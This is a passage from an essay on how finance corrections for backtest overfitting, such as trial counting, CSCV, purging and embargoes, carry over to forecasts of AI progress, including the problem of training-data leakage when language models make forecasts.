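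In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd's own published figures were also too low. The comparison is less reliable than a forecasting contest because Todd assembled the forecasts afterwards. However, it covers a period when progress sped up, so a group that extended the old pace would have been too low on almost everything.

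A shared error of this kind also changes how much credit an unusually bullish forecaster should get. If most people underestimate progress, anyone who simply expects it to be faster will beat them on many benchmarks, and will seem to have been right many times after making only one correct prediction. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario went beyond that prediction by describing the move from chatbots to models that reason in writing and then to agents, in roughly the right order, which a general optimist could have got wrong.

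## Which finance corrections carry over to AI forecasts

Finance researchers developed their corrections for data that are mostly noise. Bailey and colleagues explain that a trading signal is weak to begin with and that competition weakens it further, so an analyst needs a large sample just to show that it exists. Newton, by contrast, needed no significance test for gravity, they note, because its effects were much larger than the noise. AI progress looks more like gravity in this respect. METR's time horizon grew several thousandfold in six years, and no reasonable correction for multiple trials would make that growth disappear.

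This objection would succeed if forecasters claimed only that AI will improve, but they usually also claim to know how fast, for how long and on which tasks, and the noise is large for those claims. Suppose one forecaster expects time horizons to double every seven months and another expects every five. After a year, the first expects 3.3-fold growth and the second 5.3-fold, so their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.6. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 alone spans a factor of more than four. Turning points and jumps on single tasks are even harder to separate from noise.

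Published stock predictors lose part of their return once investors trade on them, about 32 percentage points by the figures CXO Advisory reports. This loss doesn't carry over to AI forecasts, because trading doesn't erase progress in AI.

But benchmarks change too once developers aim at them. In warning about PBO, Bailey and colleagues quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The warning also applies to AI benchmarks. Training for a particular benchmark can raise its scores faster than the underlying ability. A forecaster who extrapolates from those scores may predict the next score correctly and still overestimate what the model can do.

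### Counting trials that resemble one another

The correction for the number of trials applies to any forecast that someone chose from several, because the expected best of N results produced by luck does not depend on what the results measure. But López de Prado and Lewis (2018) explain in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods* that N is usually unknown, both because researchers hide or fail to record trials and because even a complete count is too high, since many trials are nearly the same.

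Similarity between trials can greatly reduce their effective number. Suppose 100 trials have no skill and every pair of results has the same correlation ρ. Each result is then the sum of a part common to all the trials and a part specific to that trial. Only the specific parts differ between trials, so the expected best result is √(1 − ρ) times what 100 independent trials would give.

| Correlation between trials | Expected best of 100 (standard deviations) | Equivalent number of independent trials |
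|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.56 | 2 |

Forecasting methods that use the same models, benchmarks and type of curve can easily be this similar. However, a low effective number doesn't make the winning method trustworthy, because the correction removes only the advantage from picking the best result. When the correlation is 0.9, luck in the shared part moves all 100 results together, so they can all look good on one record and fail on the next.

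López de Prado and Lewis estimate the effective number by sorting similar trials into groups and counting the groups:

1. Calculate the correlation ρ between the results of each pair of trials and convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Identical trials are at distance 0 and exact opposites at distance 1.
2. Compare the trials' full lists of distances, so that two trials count as close if they are related to all the others in the same way.
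3. Sort the trials into groups, trying every possible number of groups from several random starting points.
4. Score each grouping by how much closer the trials are to their own group than to the nearest other group, and by how consistent this is. Keep the grouping with the highest score.
5. Regroup the trials in groups that scored below average, and keep the change if it helps.

In simulations with 20 to 160 artificial series, the grouping method often found the right number of groups. AI forecasters have much less data. If two forecasting methods share only 12 scored outcomes, the correlation between their errors has a standard error of about 0.3, so the groups would partly reflect chance.

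Forecasters who cannot count the trials can assume a number and check how much it matters. *Backtesting*, a finance paper, cites as an example the finding that researchers had tested at least 316 factors as explanations of stock returns. The threshold is the expected best result, which rises slowly with the number of independent trials, from about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 trials to just over 3.2 for 1,000. If the number of trials is large, a tenfold error therefore changes the threshold by less than a third. Going from one trial to ten matters more, because it raises the threshold from zero to about 1.5.

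Some apparent trials should not count. Bailey and colleagues advise recording only the end result of a guided search, in which a program uses each attempt to choose the next. By that rule, fitting one type of curve counts as one trial even if the program adjusts the curve's constants thousands of times, and comparing five types of curve counts as five trials.

Some evidence from machine learning suggests that similarity between models limits overfitting in practice. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that the image classifiers of its time were so alike that developers could reuse a test set for longer without overfitting to it. The paper leaves open whether models for other tasks are equally similar.

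### Testing on a record that keeps rising

CSCV transfers less well to AI forecasts than counting trials does, because it largely ignores the order of the blocks. With 16 blocks, only one of the 12,870 splits puts every in-sample block before every out-of-sample block.

This does little harm if the order of the blocks carries no information, but in AI a change in training methods can make the newest blocks the most relevant. Suppose forecasting method A beats method B by a fixed margin in the first 13 blocks, and after such a change B beats A by the same margin in the last three. Each half of every split contains eight blocks, and B wins at most three of them. A therefore does better in both halves of every split, so PBO is zero even though B is the better choice from now on.

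A rolling test avoids this problem by keeping the blocks in order, but 16 blocks give at most 15 rolling tests, all from a single history. CSCV is safer when the blocks are benchmarks instead of time periods, as in the calculation suggested above for the six forecasting methods.

The minimum backtest length has a different weakness in AI because it assumes independent observations. An equivalent for forecasts would count outcomes instead of years. Suppose a method's advantage over a baseline has a standard deviation of s on a single outcome. Its average advantage over n independent outcomes then has a standard deviation of s/√n, so the best of N methods with no skill will beat the baseline by about E[max]·s/√n. With ten independent methods, E[max] is 1.54, so limiting the expected margin to half of s takes (1.54/0.5)², or about ten outcomes.

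Successive AI models share training data, developers and methods, so each one adds less information than an independent outcome would. If each model's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous model's, and the correlation halves with each additional step between models, 12 models provide about as much information as four and a half independent ones. A forecaster who would need ten independent models then needs nearly 30.

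An error that affects all models equally is worse than one that affects only some of them. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, even a very large number of models provides no more information than two independent ones. An unusually easy set of tasks could cause such an error by making every model look more capable than it is.

### Purging and embargo

Financial analysts often predict outcomes over a period, such as the next month's return. Outcomes for neighbouring dates then overlap, and some of the test data can leak into the data used for fitting. Marcos López de Prado proposed two rules to prevent this. Purging removes any observation from the fitting data if its outcome period overlaps the test period. Because the test period's effects may last, an embargo also removes observations from a short interval after it. With 1,000 observations and an embargo of 5 percent, the analyst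 drops the 50 observations that follow each test block.

A forecaster might predict each month the best benchmark score over the next six months. The test begins with the prediction for July to December 2025. The prediction made at the start of May covers May to October, so both outcomes could depend on the same models. Purging removes the five monthly observations from February to June and keeps the one from January, whose six-month window ended in June.

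Forecasters may need to purge model releases more broadly, because two models can be related even if they were released years apart. A forecaster could remove versions of the same base model, or models trained on another model's answers. In the last rolling test by Zhang and colleagues, removing models whose base was already common in the previous period would leave only 125 of the 1,115 built on widely used bases. Nguyen and Fithian applied the same principle to families of related tasks.

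An embargo would help when a test period contains a new training method. Other developers copy the method over the following months, so a curve fitted to their models already reflects the surprise the forecaster is supposed to predict. An embargo of six months would remove many of these models from the data used to fit the curve. It would matter in CSCV and other forms of cross-validation, but not in a rolling test, which never fits a forecasting method to later models.

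Both rules discard data, which is a problem when data are scarce. The comparison of six forecasting methods covered about 18 months of releases, so a single six-month embargo could remove a third of the record. Neither rule can remove what the analyst already knows about the models in the test.

### When a language model makes the forecast

Researchers increasingly ask language models to make forecasts, but the outcomes may already be in a model's training data. The usual safeguard is to test the model only on events after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data are supposed to end. Paleka and colleagues show why this date is unreliable. A version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023, and its answers denied any knowledge of later events. When told that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November, which officials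 had announced only a week earlier. The date might have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a November visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, much like an embargo.

When a model can search the web, a backtest must keep out pages published after the forecast date. FutureSearch does this by collecting 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question at the time of the forecast and letting its models search only that collection. However, a set of 1,500 questions takes about 15 million pages. The tests can also cover only events after a model's training cutoff, usually a period of months. To test longer forecasts, the AI researcher Owain Evans has proposed training a model only on data up to 2019 and asking it to predict events such as Covid-19.

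Scores can still be misleading even when dates are cleanly separated. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can copy prediction market prices, so it is circular to claim that it "matches" human forecasters. They suggest giving the model those prices openly and measuring how much it improves on them. They also found that weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions in one news-based data set, because the wording gave away the answers.

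Forecasters can also take large risks to win a comparison. Suppose 20 questions all depend on one election with even odds. An honest forecaster gives each answer 50 percent, while a gambler picks a winner and answers every question with certainty. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the honest forecaster always gets 0.25. The gambler gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, so he averages a worse score of 0.5 but still comes first half the time. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters from several starting dates, so that one event cannot decide every result.

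In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tried to predict benchmark scores without running the benchmark. They collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from research papers. For each result, a language model wrote a description of the task and test conditions, leaving out the benchmark's name and all numerical results. Other models then predicted the score from the description alone. In a check of 60 descriptions, 59 concealed the benchmark's identity and none revealed the score.

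The baseline in the table always predicts the average score of the whole test set, which a real forecaster would not know in advance. Errors are in percentage points.

| Results to predict | GPT-5's average error | Baseline's average error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 767 from 2023–2024 | 14.7 | 21.4 | 31% |
| 1,523 from 2025 | 14.8 | 23.0 | 36% |
| 79 from newly released papers | 15.0 | 25.5 | 41% |

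GPT-5's advantage was smallest on the oldest papers, where it should have been largest if the model had relied on remembered results. Park and colleagues made the last row's predictions after the papers appeared but before search engines had indexed them. With web search, the error on these papers fell to 14.1 points. For the main data, they had rejected GPT-5's own search tool because it made about 70 percent of the source papers identifiable, and used a restricted search that excluded those papers.

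Some leakage may remain, because the model that wrote the descriptions had access to the finished papers and the details it chose could contain hints about the results. The average error of almost 15 points is also large. Among the 100 biggest errors on accuracy scores, 34 came from predictions too close to the score for random guessing, and 32 came from underestimating how mistakes accumulate over several steps. GPT-5 was more useful for ranking versions of a test by difficulty.

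The task was also easier than forecasting AI progress because GPT-4 and GPT-4o already existed, and GPT-5 could have learned a great deal about their strengths. The study therefore shows that a language model can estimate how hard a new test will be for a familiar model, but not that it can predict what a future model will do.

### Remedies and their costs

Registered predictions remove most of these problems, but they take time and produce few outcomes. FutureSearch has published one such record, from a system that forecast the revenue, profit margins and payouts of every company in the S&P 500 on 5 August 2025. A simulated portfolio that bought the companies most undervalued according to those forecasts, and bet against the most overvalued, returned 26.6 percent by May 2026, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.1.

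Over nine months, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.15, so FutureSearch's 3.1 is a strong result for a single trial. But the best of 150 independent portfolios without skill would also be expected to reach about 3.1. FutureSearch dates the forecasts but not the portfolio rules, and if the rules were chosen later, the result is partly a backtest. FutureSearch compares the return with the index's 16.9 percent, but cash would be a more natural baseline because a portfolio with equal bets for and against companies has little exposure to the market.

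A registered AI forecast also needs a fixed scaffold, token budget and set of tasks. The register has to include every forecast, not only the successful ones.

A public ledger of trials serves the same purpose for backtests. *A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019) argues that researchers should disclose the results they discarded, and gives a real example. More recently, Dehkordi and colleagues kept a ledger of 545 trials. Software can record every run with little effort, but it will miss a curve that a researcher rejected after glancing at a plot, as well as what the researcher learned from other people's work on the same public scores.

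When there is no record of which analyses were tried, a forecaster can report every reasonable version instead of one. METR did something close to this in January 2026, when it published doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days for three different start dates. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours is about five doublings short of one working month (167 hours). At the three rates, the horizon would reach one month in July 2028, September 2027 and February 2027. The choice of start date alone can therefore move the forecast by 17 months, which a reader who saw only one of these dates would not know.

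The range still depends on what the forecaster considers reasonable, and it is not a probability interval. All the versions can share an error, as METR's do if its tasks are unrepresentative. The number of versions also becomes unmanageable when there are as many choices as Li and colleagues found in scaling-law studies.

Comparing a forecast with a naive trend takes almost no effort and can show that an elaborate method adds little. Park and colleagues included a simple average for this purpose, while Pimpale and colleagues compared their six methods only with one another. The choice of baseline can make a method look better than it is, so the forecaster should name the baseline in advance.

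In the remedy closest to a full registered test, Leinweber and Sisk presented a strategy and promised to publish its results on new data six months later. They called this "model sequestration", which Bailey and colleagues describe as an extreme form of hold-out. LeCompte's *Watsonizing Financial Markets?* describes a 2011 paper by the same two researchers in which a strategy based on news sentiment beat the S&P 500 by 11.5 percent. That test covered nine months of 2010, so it may not be the one they had announced.

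Sequestration is practical for AI because important models appear every few months. Ruan and colleagues came close to it with the formulas they tested after four months. Such a short wait can reveal a badly overfitted formula, but developers may not change their methods in that time. Sequestration also works only if researchers publish every result, and Ruan and colleagues omitted the results for two of their formulas.
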